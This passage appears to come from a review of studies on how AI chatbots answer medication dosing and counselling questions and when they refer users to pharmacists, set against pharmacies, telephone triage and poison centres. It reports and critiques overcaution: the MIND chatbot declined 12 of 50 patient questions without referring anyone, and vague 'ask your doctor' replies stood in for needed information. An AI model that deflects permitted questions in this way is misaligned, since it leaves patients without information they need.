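DoseBench covers two drugs, American labels and adults. The annotators assumed these adults were healthy unless the question indicated otherwise. A false approval means the model approved a dose that breaks a label rule, and that dose could be slightly early or several times too large, so the false approval rates don't show how many users would be harmed. The questions also aren't a representative sample of what people ask.

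The AMBIGUOUS label also makes the scoring a little unfair. Annotators used it for most questions about side effects, but the models were instructed to use it when information was incomplete, conflicting or insufficient. A model could therefore give a sensible answer about a side effect and still be marked wrong.

The choice of models matters more. Five are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the two newest GPT models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Extended reasoning should help with working through several doses over 24 hours, so today's strongest models would probably score much higher. The results are more relevant to the small, cheap models a company might choose for a high-volume chatbot.

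DoseBench required every model to pick one of three answers, so it can show that a model identified missing information, but not that the model would ask the user when they took their last tablet.

### Doses for people with weak kidneys

The kidneys remove many drugs from the body. If the kidneys work poorly, a drug taken at a normal dose can build up to a harmful level, so the prescriber may need to reduce the dose. Doctors judge kidney function partly from the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute.

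In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) used the records of 100 older patients from a German rehabilitation ward, who took an average of 11 drugs. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Scite (a research tool) each patient's GFR and medication list, and asked whether any dose should change. They asked in English and German and repeated the questions eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers.

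A pharmacist scored the answers out of 21 points. Eight points were for the correctness and accuracy of the doses, and eight were for citing sources and choosing suitable ones. A chatbot that got every dose right could therefore still lose more than a third of the points for poor references. The pharmacist also deducted points for faults such as irrelevant information, which is how one answer scored −19%. ChatGPT in English had the highest median score, 76%, and Gemini in German had the lowest, 43%.

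Scores fell as kidney function got worse for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite, though the correlations were fairly weak (−0.22 to −0.36). Potential harm rose, with stronger correlations (0.40 to 0.48), but still averaged around "mild" even in the patients with the weakest kidneys. Only eight patients had severely reduced function and none had kidney failure, so there is the least evidence on the patients for whom the dose matters most. The scorer knew which chatbot had written each answer, and the models date from October 2024.

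Total scores hardly changed over the eight days. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) got much less consistent answers when they asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in mid-2025. Their three invented patients all had acute kidney injury, and two were children on continuous dialysis. When an investigator asked ChatGPT the same question three times, the highest daily dose averaged nearly six times the lowest. Average agreement with published recommendations was 63%, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians.

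These findings don't necessarily conflict. Barbonus and colleagues compared quality scores, and two different doses can earn the same score. The cases in *User Beware* were also much harder, and even experts often recommend a range of doses for such patients.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, includes cases where GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro were given laboratory values but failed to infer, for example, that the patient had poor kidney function and needed a different prescription. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

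In all of this research, clinicians or researchers posing as clinicians asked the questions and supplied the test results. A patient who asks whether their dose is right for their kidneys usually can't supply those results. Unless the chatbot has access to a recent blood test, it should refer the patient to a pharmacist or prescriber who does.

### What a calculator could settle

Kousar and colleagues built a simple program that applies fixed rules to check painkiller doses, and it did far worse than any of the language models. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions (16.5%) and got 13 of those right.

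The program's main problem was reading the questions. It used fixed text patterns to find the drug, dose and time, and could not process 189 questions, including 162 where it couldn't extract the timing. People write "before bed" or "since yesterday", and some questions mention no time because they don't need one, such as whether 1,500 mg is too much to take at once. The program also rejected questions that mentioned a medicine it didn't handle.

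Its rules were incomplete too. It checked the interval and the 24-hour total but not the size of a single dose. It also assumed that the user's next dose would be the recommended one, even if they proposed a different amount. These gaps may explain some of its errors on the questions it could read.

A language model is much better at reading such messages, so the natural design is for the model to extract the facts and a fixed program to apply the rules. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on 55 medical calculators. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each calculator in advance. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient's notes and filled in the inputs. The system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right, compared with 69.5% when a trained version of Qwen3-8B produced the answers itself.

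One of the calculators estimates creatinine clearance, the kidney measure in MedPIC-Bench's tramadol question. For a man, the formula is:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

An 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 has an estimated creatinine clearance of (53 × 48) ÷ (72 × 1.4), or about 25 mL/min. That is below the cutoff of 30, so he would need a reduced dose of tramadol. When Hou and colleagues tested Lingshu-32B, it mentioned the clearance but didn't take it into account. A program that compares the clearance with the cutoff can't make that error.

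The programs need testing as well. Of the 146 errors that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 80 came from extracting the wrong facts and 66 from the programs. One program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone" and found the shorter word inside the longer one, so it converted the dose using the wrong steroid. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of the benchmark behind this test, found more than 20 errors in its official calculators, including wrong numbers in a common formula for kidney function. The rules for painkillers are much shorter, so a developer could test every limit, including a dose at exactly six hours and one at exactly 24 hours.

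A program has to treat missing facts more carefully in a chat than in a patient's notes. Zhong and colleagues told their model to record a yes-or-no item as "false" if the notes didn't mention it. That may be reasonable for a medical history, but it would be dangerous for a dose checker, because someone who doesn't mention a cold remedy may still have taken one. The dose checker has to record "unknown" and have the chatbot ask.

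Given the right facts, a program could work out whether a dose is too large, whether enough time has passed since the last one, whether the 24-hour total is too high and when the next dose is allowed. With a database of products, it could also detect when two brands share an ingredient. In principle, the program could answer the 188 DoseBench questions labelled YES or NO, which are about four in five of the total.

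Some of the remaining questions can be answered with one more fact, but others need a health professional. The Tylenol label tells people with liver disease to ask a doctor before taking it, and people on warfarin to ask a doctor or pharmacist. A dose checker can include these instructions as referral rules. It should also stop calculating the next dose if the user has already taken too much, as in the toothache example, because the label says to get medical help or call a poison centre right away in that case.

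## Patient counselling and the advice to ask a pharmacist

A program can check a dose against a limit, but many questions about medicines don't involve one. Someone starting a new drug may want to know whether the nausea will pass, or what to do about a missed tablet. Pharmacists cover these points in patient counselling, the conversation they have with someone who collects a new medicine.

### What counselling covers

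Here is roughly what a pharmacist would tell someone starting apixaban, a blood thinner:

| Topic | Advice about apixaban |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It lowers your risk of a clot or stroke. You won't feel it working. |
| How to take it | Take it twice a day, with or without food. Don't stop without advice, because your risk of a stroke would go back up. |
| Side effects | You may bruise more easily, and small cuts will bleed for longer. |
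| Missed doses | Take the tablet when you remember, if it's still the same day. Don't double the next dose. |
| Storage | Keep it at room temperature, away from children. |
| When to seek help | Get emergency care for black stools, bleeding that won't stop or a blow to the head. |

Patients often go home without some of the information they need about their medicines. In *Patients' Perspective of Medication Safety in a Structurally Burdened Healthcare System*, patients describe doctors who didn't mention side effects or how long to take a medicine. One woman in *Barriers affecting medication adherence to dienogest among patients with ovarian endometriosis* usually took her hormone tablet at 9pm, forgot it one day and only remembered the next evening. The doctors had finished work, and she didn't know whether to take it "or who to ask".

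Chatbots can leave out the same things. Abanmy, Al-Ghreimil and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 how to use three drugs and what to watch out for. Four pharmacy experts and 33 trainee pharmacists compared its replies with a standard set of leaflets. The experts judged most replies correct but nearly all incomplete. Replies often left out missed doses and interactions, and some apixaban replies didn't warn against stopping the drug suddenly.

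The comparison is a little harsh, because a reply to a one-line question will be shorter than a leaflet, and a user can ask about missed doses later. But someone who doesn't know that stopping apixaban is dangerous has no reason to ask about it.

### Comparisons with medicines information services

Many hospitals have a medicines information service, where pharmacists or doctors research difficult drug questions, mostly for other clinicians. Two studies tested chatbots on questions that these services had already answered. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used enquiries from Hannover Medical School, and *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries* (Yorkston, Borrie and Chin, 2026) used enquiries from Christchurch, New Zealand.

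Other researchers started with patients' questions. Senngam (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, used questions that people had posted online in Thai. Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, asked chatbots 11 common questions about each of five blood thinners. Drug Topics' *Can ChatGPT Be Trusted to Provide Medication Information to Patients?* (2024) reports a study in which Cornelison and colleagues asked 12 standard questions about each of 20 widely used drugs.

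| Study | Questions | Chatbots and date | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues | 70 from clinicians | ChatGPT-3.5, 2023 | Three doctors | Errors in 33% to 56% of chatbot answers and 6% to 17% of the service's answers |
| Drug Topics (Cornelison) | 240 for patients | ChatGPT-3.5, November 2023 | Two reviewers | 92.5% correct, 80.8% complete |
| Yorkston and colleagues | 20 from clinicians | Copilot and Gemini, January and May 2024 | Consensus scoring against the service's answers | In January, 4 Copilot and 2 Gemini answers were complete and risk-free; none was high-risk |
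| Senngam | 76 from the public | GPT-4o, Gemini and Copilot, March 2025 | Clinical pharmacists | ChatGPT about 50% accurate; all three gave a high-risk answer about pregnancy or breastfeeding |
| Khan and colleagues | 55 for patients | ChatGPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | Two blinded pharmacists | All three averaged at least 4.4 out of 5 |

The ChatGPT-3.5 results are out of date. In the Hannover study, it described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, a mistake that would be surprising from a current model. The three doctors preferred the service's answer at least 97% of the time, but they recognised nearly every chatbot answer as AI-written, so the blinding failed. The Christchurch study came out in 2026 but tested chatbots that were already two years old.

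The pregnancy answers in the Thai study are more worrying. All three chatbots failed to recommend contraception to someone taking a medicine that requires it. A reader couldn't tell from such an answer that anything was missing. As on DoseBench, the chatbots repeated their wrong answers when asked again, even two weeks later.

Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, reviewed 14 studies published up to January 2025, many of which tested ChatGPT-3.5. Its scores varied widely. It was correct 92.5% of the time in Cornelison's study but 50% in a comparison with a drug information centre. On questions from hospital pharmacy practice, only 26% of its answers were both correct and complete.

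Some of this variation comes from scoring. Al-Arkee and colleagues found that some studies counted an answer as complete if it contained certain keywords, while others required all the critical information. But much of it probably comes from differences in the questions. "What happens if I miss a dose?" has an answer in every leaflet, whereas clinicians contact a medicines information service when the leaflet doesn't answer their question. Of the 70 Hannover enquiries, 68 were about a particular patient. A chatbot's average score is therefore a poor basis for a referral rule unless the test questions resemble the ones its users ask.

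### Newer models

By March 2025, chatbots could match expert-written answers to common questions. In the blood thinner study, ChatGPT-4.5 averaged 4.85 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.61 for reference answers that a clinical pharmacist wrote and a cardiologist checked. The models were about equally good on the four newer drugs, but Gemini did worse than the others on warfarin, which needs regular blood tests and frequent dose changes.

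Later models answer more pharmacy questions correctly. In *DrugRAG* (2025), GPT-5 scored 92% on 141 questions in the style of a pharmacy licensing exam. Like the written tests of prescription review, these questions measure only knowledge.

None of the comparisons with a medicines information service used a 2026 model. The nearest evidence is from *MIRA*, in which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on many rewordings of 60 low-risk health questions, including one about folic acid before pregnancy. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 responses.

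Completeness was a bigger problem. The models left out more information and gave fewer concrete next steps when the question used plain words instead of medical terms. This could partly reflect the scoring. The researchers scored both answers against the same checklist, but someone who asks how a vaccine "helps protect the body" may want less detail than someone who asks about its "mechanism of immune protection". Still, patients who don't know the medical terms need the next steps at least as much as anyone else.

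### How studies score "ask your pharmacist"

Studies differ on whether a referral helps or hurts a chatbot's score. Cornelison's reviewers took marks off when ChatGPT answered questions about drug interactions by saying, "Inform your doctor about all medications you're taking to avoid potential interactions." They wanted it to name the drugs that interact.

Gemini lost marks in a similar way when Khan and colleagues asked whether someone on warfarin can drink alcohol. It answered that alcohol could increase the risk of bleeding and that it was best to talk to a doctor. The pharmacists gave this 3 out of 5 for completeness because it didn't give a drinking limit or warn against binge drinking. ChatGPT also recommended talking to a doctor, but it gave a limit, warned about binge drinking and listed signs of bleeding, and it scored 4.

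In *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) deducted three points out of ten for not answering the question directly, two for an incomplete answer and two for advice that ignored the patient's circumstances. Under these rules, a chatbot that said only "ask your pharmacist" could lose seven points, even if the question did need a pharmacist.

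Xu and colleagues use a more useful rule, called the removal test. The scorer imagines the response without "consult your doctor" and similar phrases. If the rest still helps the user judge their situation, those phrases were only disclaimers; otherwise, the model has deflected the question. Advice to get urgent care for specific warning signs doesn't count as a disclaimer, because it is part of the medical content.

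Disclaimers and referrals can also follow different trends. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" in answers to 500 patient questions. The rate fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to under 1% for the 2025 models. They excluded "consult your physician", so this decline doesn't show how often models refer people.

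Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted how often language models advise seeing a professional. They gave 41 models descriptions of mental health problems, written as if by a patient, a relative or a clinician. When patients or relatives asked about medication, more than 95% of the responses gave this advice, compared with 58% when a clinician asked. These figures are uncertain, since two people reading the same response agreed only 77% of the time on whether it contained such advice.

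MIRA's models, by contrast, almost never deflected a question or added a noticeable disclaimer. Current models therefore seem to separate general health questions from personal ones, but they may not recognize which personal questions need a professional.

### MIND and the value of not answering

Some researchers count a refusal to answer as a safety feature. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026) describes MIND, a chatbot the researchers built to draw its answers from patient education material. They asked it 50 questions about escitalopram, an antidepressant. It answered 38 and said it couldn't find the information for the other 12. It generally couldn't answer questions about interactions.

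Hish and colleagues describe this as appropriate deferral to a clinician. But when someone asked whether escitalopram would change their personality, MIND replied only that it "couldn't find relevant information in the documents". This is an abstention rather than a referral, because the model declined to answer without telling the patient to contact anyone.

The study also left those 12 questions out of its comparison with ChatGPT, which had answered all 50, so declining them did not lower MIND's safety rating. On the other 38, ten psychiatrists rated the two about equally safe (83.9% for MIND and 83.4% for ChatGPT, using responses from mid-2025).

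The psychiatrists said that these questions needed discussion with a doctor 84.5% of the time. Neither chatbot's referrals correlated significantly with their judgements, but this was a weak test because there were only 38 questions, the psychiatrists said yes to most of them, and they agreed with each other only slightly.

### Should a chatbot refer people often?

Hish and colleagues argue that most interaction questions depend heavily on context, so a cautious chatbot should leave them to a clinician. One of MIND's own answers is good evidence for this. The question was whether a 65-year-old man with coronary artery disease and mild Alzheimer's could take escitalopram with donepezil, aspirin and atorvastatin. The answer was that there was no specific reason to avoid the combination, with warnings about bleeding and low sodium and advice that his doctor should monitor him. Escitalopram and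 donepezil can both disturb the heart's rhythm, which a pharmacist would want to check in a man with heart disease, but the answer left this out and his family couldn't have known it was missing.

This is a strong argument for referring that man, but a much weaker one for referring someone who wants to know where to store their tablets. Even for him, just saying "ask a clinician" would be a poor reply, because his family wouldn't know to ask about his heart.

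The main argument against frequent referral is that it works no better than a standing disclaimer. A referral can also replace information the patient needs. Flathers and colleagues asked language models to recommend treatment for binge-eating disorder. Lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for the disorder, appeared in 92% of responses to clinicians but only 18% of responses to patients. A patient who is told to see a doctor, but not that a drug exists, may not know to ask about it.

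A pharmacist may not handle the question well either. In *Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness*, researchers posing as patients with suspected serious drug reactions visited 384 pharmacies in Jordan. Only 31% of the pharmacists gathered enough information for an adequate assessment.

One reply is that an extra sentence recommending a pharmacist takes little time to read if the chatbot has already answered the question. Another is that clinicians seem to want a high referral rate, at least for antidepressants. And the Jordanian pharmacists' poor results don't show that a chatbot would have done better.

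These replies justify mentioning a professional often, but not vaguely. The psychiatrists weren't asked how soon each conversation should happen, and many questions about an antidepressant can wait for the next appointment. A chatbot that says when a question can wait can mention the doctor in most of its answers and still make clear which patients should call today.

### What a useful referral contains

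A useful referral tells the user five things:

- who to contact, which should be a service that is open and can deal with the problem
- how soon to contact them
- why this question needs a human
- what to say or ask, including facts that the user might not think to mention
- what to do in the meantime, especially whether to take the next dose

The sentence that lost marks in Cornelison's study has only the first of these and a vague version of the third. Suppose that a 70-year-old woman has taken prescribed naproxen for arthritis for years. She has just collected sertraline, an antidepressant, and asks whether she can take the two together. A better reply would be:

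> You can take them together, but both make stomach bleeding more likely, and the risk is higher at your age. Today, phone the pharmacy that filled your prescription and ask whether you need a medicine to protect your stomach or a different painkiller. Tell them if you've ever had an ulcer or if you take aspirin or a blood thinner. Until you've spoken to them, keep taking naproxen as usual and don't start the sertraline. A day's delay is fine. If your stools turn black or you vomit blood, go to an emergency department.

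This reply passes the removal test because, if the advice to phone the pharmacy were cut, she would still know the risk and which symptoms are dangerous.

The advice has to change with the situation. If she writes at ten at night, she can wait until morning to ask the pharmacist, because she hasn't started the sertraline. If she has already taken both drugs for a month, the chatbot shouldn't tell her to hold off on the sertraline, because stopping it suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. If her stools are already black, she should go straight to the emergency department.

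## How pharmacists and telephone services decide whom to refer

Pharmacists, nurses and poison centre staff have long had to decide which questions they can answer themselves and which need a doctor. They usually ask a fixed list of questions to help them decide, and several studies have measured how often they decide correctly.

### Questions at the pharmacy counter

WWHAM is a list of five questions: **W**ho is the patient, **W**hat are the symptoms, **H**ow long have they lasted, what **A**ction has the patient taken, and which **M**edicines does the patient take? According to *Enhancing Self-Care Consultation Skills in Pharmacy Education*, community pharmacists in the United Kingdom use it widely, though some conditions need extra questions.

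Pharmacists use WWHAM only to collect facts. They refer the patient if any of those facts is a **red flag**, which calls for human assessment whatever else is true. At a pharmacy counter, a doctor usually makes that assessment.

*Self-care counselling for gastrointestinal symptoms in community pharmacies* (Daoud, Alhanouti and colleagues, 2026) includes a written case that illustrates how pharmacists decide whom to refer. A customer asks for something for their father, who has a burning feeling in his stomach.

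| Question | Answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it for? | A man of 65 | Serious causes are more common at his age |
| What are the symptoms? | Frequent burning, and another warning symptom | Trouble swallowing, weight loss, vomiting blood or black stools can mean an ulcer or cancer |
| How long? | Too long for self-care | A short bout is more likely to be harmless |
| Action taken? | An over-the-counter medicine, which didn't help | Another packet could delay a diagnosis |
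| Medicines? | Low-dose aspirin | Aspirin can cause ulcers and make them bleed |

The case contains six red flags, counting the frequency separately, so the father should see a doctor. But the customer mentions only the burning at first. A pharmacist who doesn't ask more questions has no reason to refer the father.

The red flags depend on the complaint. In *History taking and response to an adult diarrheal case*, the customer asks for a diarrhoea medicine and the red flag is blood in the stool. The right response is to supply rehydration salts and send the patient to a health facility immediately. The customer may not mention the blood when asked "What are the symptoms?", so the pharmacist may have to ask about it directly.

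LQQTSFA is a more detailed list of questions about the symptom: location, quality, quantity, timing, setting, factors that make it better or worse, and associated symptoms. Kinoshita (2025), in *Symptom-Based Assessment and Advice to Seek Medical Attention by Community Pharmacists*, describes a man in his seventies who said he was constipated. By asking about quality and quantity, the pharmacist learned that he was having three or four soft or watery stools a day, and by asking about timing, linked them to a laxative he was buying himself. The pharmacist told him to stop taking it and sent a report to his doctor. A chatbot that accepted "constipation" without asking more might have recommended another laxative. Kinoshita reports only three cases, all successful, so we can't tell from them how often the questions uncover such problems.

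Pharmacists often skip these lists. Chladek, Jaiswal and colleagues recorded 32 consultations with older adults in American pharmacies for *An Exploratory Study of Over-the-Counter Medication Counseling Topics in Community Pharmacies* (2026). Product details came up in 28 consultations, symptom details in six, and the suitability of self-care in one. The pharmacists knew that they were in a study and that the symptoms were hypothetical, so the safety questions may have seemed unnecessary.

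### One hundred visits to Swedish pharmacies

Daoud and colleagues tested pharmacy staff who did not know which customers were part of the study. In autumn 2025, two pharmacy students visited 50 pharmacies in Gothenburg. At each, they asked for advice about the father's heartburn and about a 46-year-old mother's constipation, almost always from different staff members. Both cases warranted a referral, but the students gave the details only if staff asked.

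Of the 100 staff, 24 referred the parent to a doctor immediately, and another 13 recommended seeing a doctor if the symptoms persisted after treatment. Eighty-five recommended at least one over-the-counter medicine.

Swedish pharmacies let staff without a pharmacy degree give this advice after in-house training, which takes about 17 hours. Staff with a degree referred more often, but the two cases gave very different results:

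| Referred at once | Pharmacy degree | No pharmacy degree |
|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 9 of 25 (36%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Constipation | 6 of 18 (33%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Both cases | 15 of 43 (35%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and part of it arose because staff with a degree happened to get more of the heartburn visits, which led to more referrals. If both groups had seen the two cases equally often, the rates would have been about 35% and 21%. The difference on constipation is larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.029), but it is based on seven referrals.

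Staff who referred at once had asked a median of three questions about red flags, compared with two for the others. None of the ten staff who asked no such questions referred at once, and all three who asked five or more did. Nobody asked about weight loss, and only four asked about black stools or vomiting.

The duration of the symptoms was a red flag in both cases, but 30 of the 47 staff who asked about it did not refer at once. Language models made a similar mistake on MedPIC-Bench, where they often mentioned the deciding fact and then gave advice that didn't account for it.

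The study covers one city during the day, and 27 of the staff were students or wore no badge that showed their training. Real customers may volunteer more information than the students who posed as customers did, which would make red flags easier to spot. Every case needed a doctor, so someone who referred every customer would have scored 100%. The results therefore measure under-referral at these pharmacies but not over-referral.

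### A referral rate of 38% in France

Bedhomme, Pradeleix and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical interventions in self-medication*, report that French pharmacists proposed a medical consultation in 38.1% of cases. This does not show that French pharmacists are more careful than Swedish ones, because the Swedish percentage measures something different.

The French study collected 3,366 requests from 201 pharmacies. In each, a customer had asked for a particular medicine and the pharmacist had found a problem. The study left out sales that went through without a problem. If pharmacists intervened in one request in 20 (an invented figure), the consultation rate across all requests would be about 2%. The study also excluded customers who came in for advice, as the Swedish students did.

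French law explains some of the referrals too. Of the interventions, 34.8% happened because the customer wanted a prescription-only medicine, which may leave the pharmacist little choice but to suggest a doctor. Pharmacists gave the limits of their own advice as the reason for intervening in only 10.4% of cases. Nobody checked whether each referral was necessary, so the 38.1% doesn't measure how often the pharmacists were right.

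The French data are more useful for showing how pharmacists find problems. Conversation helped pharmacists detect 95.2% of them, the patient's medication history 12.7%, and the shared pharmacy record 3.2%. A chatbot without access to records could therefore find many of the same problems if it asked good questions. Both the chatbot and a pharmacist who seldom opens the record might still miss problems that only a record would reveal.

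### Telephone triage

Telephone services triage callers, or sort them by how urgently they need care. **Under-triage** means advising less urgent care than the reference judgement indicates, and **over-triage** means advising more urgent care.

NHS 111, England's urgent-care line, does this in two steps. A call handler without medical training works through questions from a computer program, which leads to a level of urgency. About half of callers then get a call back from a clinician, usually a nurse, who assesses them again with the help of different software. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, compared the two steps for 98,946 calls that went through both:

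| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within two hours | 71% | 20% |
| Share of those callers who went to an emergency department within a day | 21% | 46% |
| Share of all emergency department visitors rated as needing care within six hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Share of the most urgent emergency department patients rated as needing care within one hour | 52.5% | 23.2% |

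The call handlers sent far too many people for urgent care but missed fewer of those who needed it. The clinicians downgraded most of the unnecessary urgent referrals, but also downgraded some people who did need urgent care. A chatbot that hands uncertain questions to a pharmacist would work in much the same way, so its developer would have to check the pharmacist's decisions as well as the chatbot's.

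These figures probably overstate the clinicians' accuracy, because callers are more likely to go to an emergency department if a nurse has just told them to. However, some apparent misses may not have been mistakes. The clinicians rated 18.6% of the patients who were later admitted as able to wait more than six hours, but nearly two-thirds of those patients left hospital within a day.

The odds of a possible under-triage varied among clinicians and were about 16 times as high near the top of the range as near the bottom. They were also 66% higher in calls of up to five minutes than in calls of 10 to 15 minutes.

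Other telephone services report a wide range of error rates. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* covers Belgian telephone operators and nurses who work for groups of family doctors. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* covers a children's line staffed by nurses and doctors.

| Service | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
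| Nurses for family doctors | 69% | 19% | Not given |
| Belgian operators, judged by physicians | 71% | 12% | 17% |
| Swiss children's line, judged by peer reviewers | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |

The Swiss service may well be better, but it also had different judges. Reviewers examined 45 suspected under-triages and 76 suspected over-triages, and the final counts were 21 and 25. A stricter panel would have found higher error rates in the same calls.

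Averages can also hide poor results for high-risk patients. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a review that found telephone triage safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of urgent patients and only 46% in high-risk groups. Similarly, in the NHS 111 figures, the clinicians possibly under-triaged 18.6% of the patients who were later admitted to hospital but only 1.5% of all calls, because most callers never needed a hospital bed.

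### Poison centres

Poison centres handle some of the medication questions that people ask after a mistake. American centres received reports of 361,402 accidental medication errors in 2024, according to *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026). The paper's admission rate implies that about 7,000 errors outside healthcare facilities led to hospital admission that year, or roughly 2% of all the errors reported. Between 2000 and 2024, heart and blood pressure drugs accounted for a quarter of the admissions, and accidentally taking a medicine twice accounted for about one in seven.

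Much of the sorting depends on the dose. *webPOISONCONTROL* (2016) describes an online tool that follows written rules for more than 1,200 ingredients:

1. The tool first checks that its rules apply. The person must have no symptoms, must have swallowed only one product and must not be suicidal, pregnant or seriously ill.
2. The user enters the product, the amount, the time and the person's age and, if necessary, weight.
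3. The tool compares the dose with a limit for that ingredient.
4. It tells the user to stay at home, call a poison centre or go to an emergency department. Those who stay at home get a list of symptoms to watch for.

Suppose the limit for a medicine is 10 mg per kilogram, or 120 mg for a 12 kg toddler. The toddler can stay at home after swallowing 100 mg, but not after swallowing 150 mg. The tool often sets a lower limit for the public than for poison centre staff, who can ask more questions before deciding.

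Most people who call a poison centre don't need a hospital. In 2024, 66.6% of American cases were managed where they happened, without medical intervention (*National poison center statistics, 2024*). That figure understates how often the centres keep callers at home, because 24% of cases came from healthcare facilities (America's Poison Centers, 2026). In 2025, 93% of the Minnesota Regional Poison Center's cases from people's homes were managed there, according to its *Annual Reports*.

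In *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*, Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 45% of the callers who stayed at home would have gone to hospital if there had been no poison centre. This is the average of nine studies, whose results ranged from 22% to 70%. Most of the studies asked callers what they would otherwise have done. America's Poison Centers paid for the report.

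It is harder to say how often poison centres make mistakes, because they often don't learn what happened next. In early 2015, they followed up only 30% of comparable cases that they had managed at home. Chary, Reid and Litovitz (2026), in *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree*, instead compared one centre's advice with that of two online tools on 800 low-risk cases:

| | Stay at home | Call a poison centre | Emergency department |
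|---|---|---|---|
| Poison centre staff | 740 | – | 60 |
| webPOISONCONTROL | 499 | 287 | 14 |
| PoisonHelp | 138 | 662 | 0 |

PoisonHelp directed 662 people to call the centre, whose staff had kept 603 of them at home. webPOISONCONTROL made 375 fewer such referrals. It kept three people at home whom the staff had sent to hospital, compared with one for PoisonHelp, and the researchers judged that two of those three hadn't needed to go. In this sample, PoisonHelp's extra referrals added very little safety. But toxicologists entered the details, and a worried parent might enter them less accurately. The comparison also comes from the organisation that owns webPOISONCONTROL.

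### Error limits in trauma care

Ambulance crews have to decide whether an injured person needs a trauma centre, a hospital with surgeons ready at all hours. The American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for these hospitals in the United States, publishes separate limits for the two kinds of error, 5% for under-triage and about 35% for over-triage. Older editions of its standards allowed up to 50% over-triage.

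The limits are so unequal because missing a serious injury does much more harm than transferring someone unnecessarily. Someone bleeding internally may die if the nearest hospital can't operate, whereas sending someone with a broken wrist to a trauma centre mostly wastes money and staff time. Crews can't see internal injuries, and some badly injured people look well at first. With only the signs available, crews can't catch nearly all the badly injured without also transferring many people who turn out to be fine.

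Researchers define over-triage in two ways, and the number of unnecessary transfers a 35% limit allows depends on which definition is used. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 injured people are severely hurt, and that crews take 95 of those 100 to a trauma centre. If over-triage means the share of the other 1,900 who are also taken there, the limit allows 665 unnecessary transfers. If it means the share of everyone taken to the trauma centre who didn't need it, the limit allows only 51.

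Over-triage still needs a limit, because patients given too high a priority can delay care for the others. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* includes a California study of 148 patients. Responders gave 22 of them the highest priority, including the only two who turned out to need it. Those two had to share that priority with 20 patients who didn't need it.

A chatbot's developer could set separate limits in the same way, but shouldn't copy the numbers. An unnecessary call to a poison centre costs much less than an unnecessary ambulance, so the acceptable rate of over-referral should differ between services.

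### People as a standard for a model

A chatbot that only matched the Gothenburg staff would fail to refer three of every four people who needed a doctor straight away. That standard is too low, especially since a chatbot can ask about every red flag in every conversation. Doing better than those staff would help their customers, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot was safe.

A developer can't use a human service's referral rate as a target. Poison centres keep most callers at home because most callers have swallowed very little, and French pharmacists refer some customers because the law stops them from selling a medicine. A chatbot with different users would have a different rate even if it made every decision correctly.

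Human results are most useful when people and models handle the same cases. A fair test would hold back facts until someone asks for them, as the Swedish students did, and would include many people who don't need a referral. It would also report how much individual pharmacists differ, since an average can hide differences as large as those between clinicians at NHS 111. The correct answers would have to come from another source, such as an expert panel, or the test would count the pharmacists' mistakes as correct.

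A chatbot that made errors as often as the service it replaced would still be less safe, because asking again is less likely to correct them. An NHS 111 caller often speaks to a second person, and a customer who gets poor advice at one pharmacy may get better advice at the next. On DoseBench, models that gave a wrong answer usually repeated it when asked again.

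## How well models judge the urgency of a patient's problem

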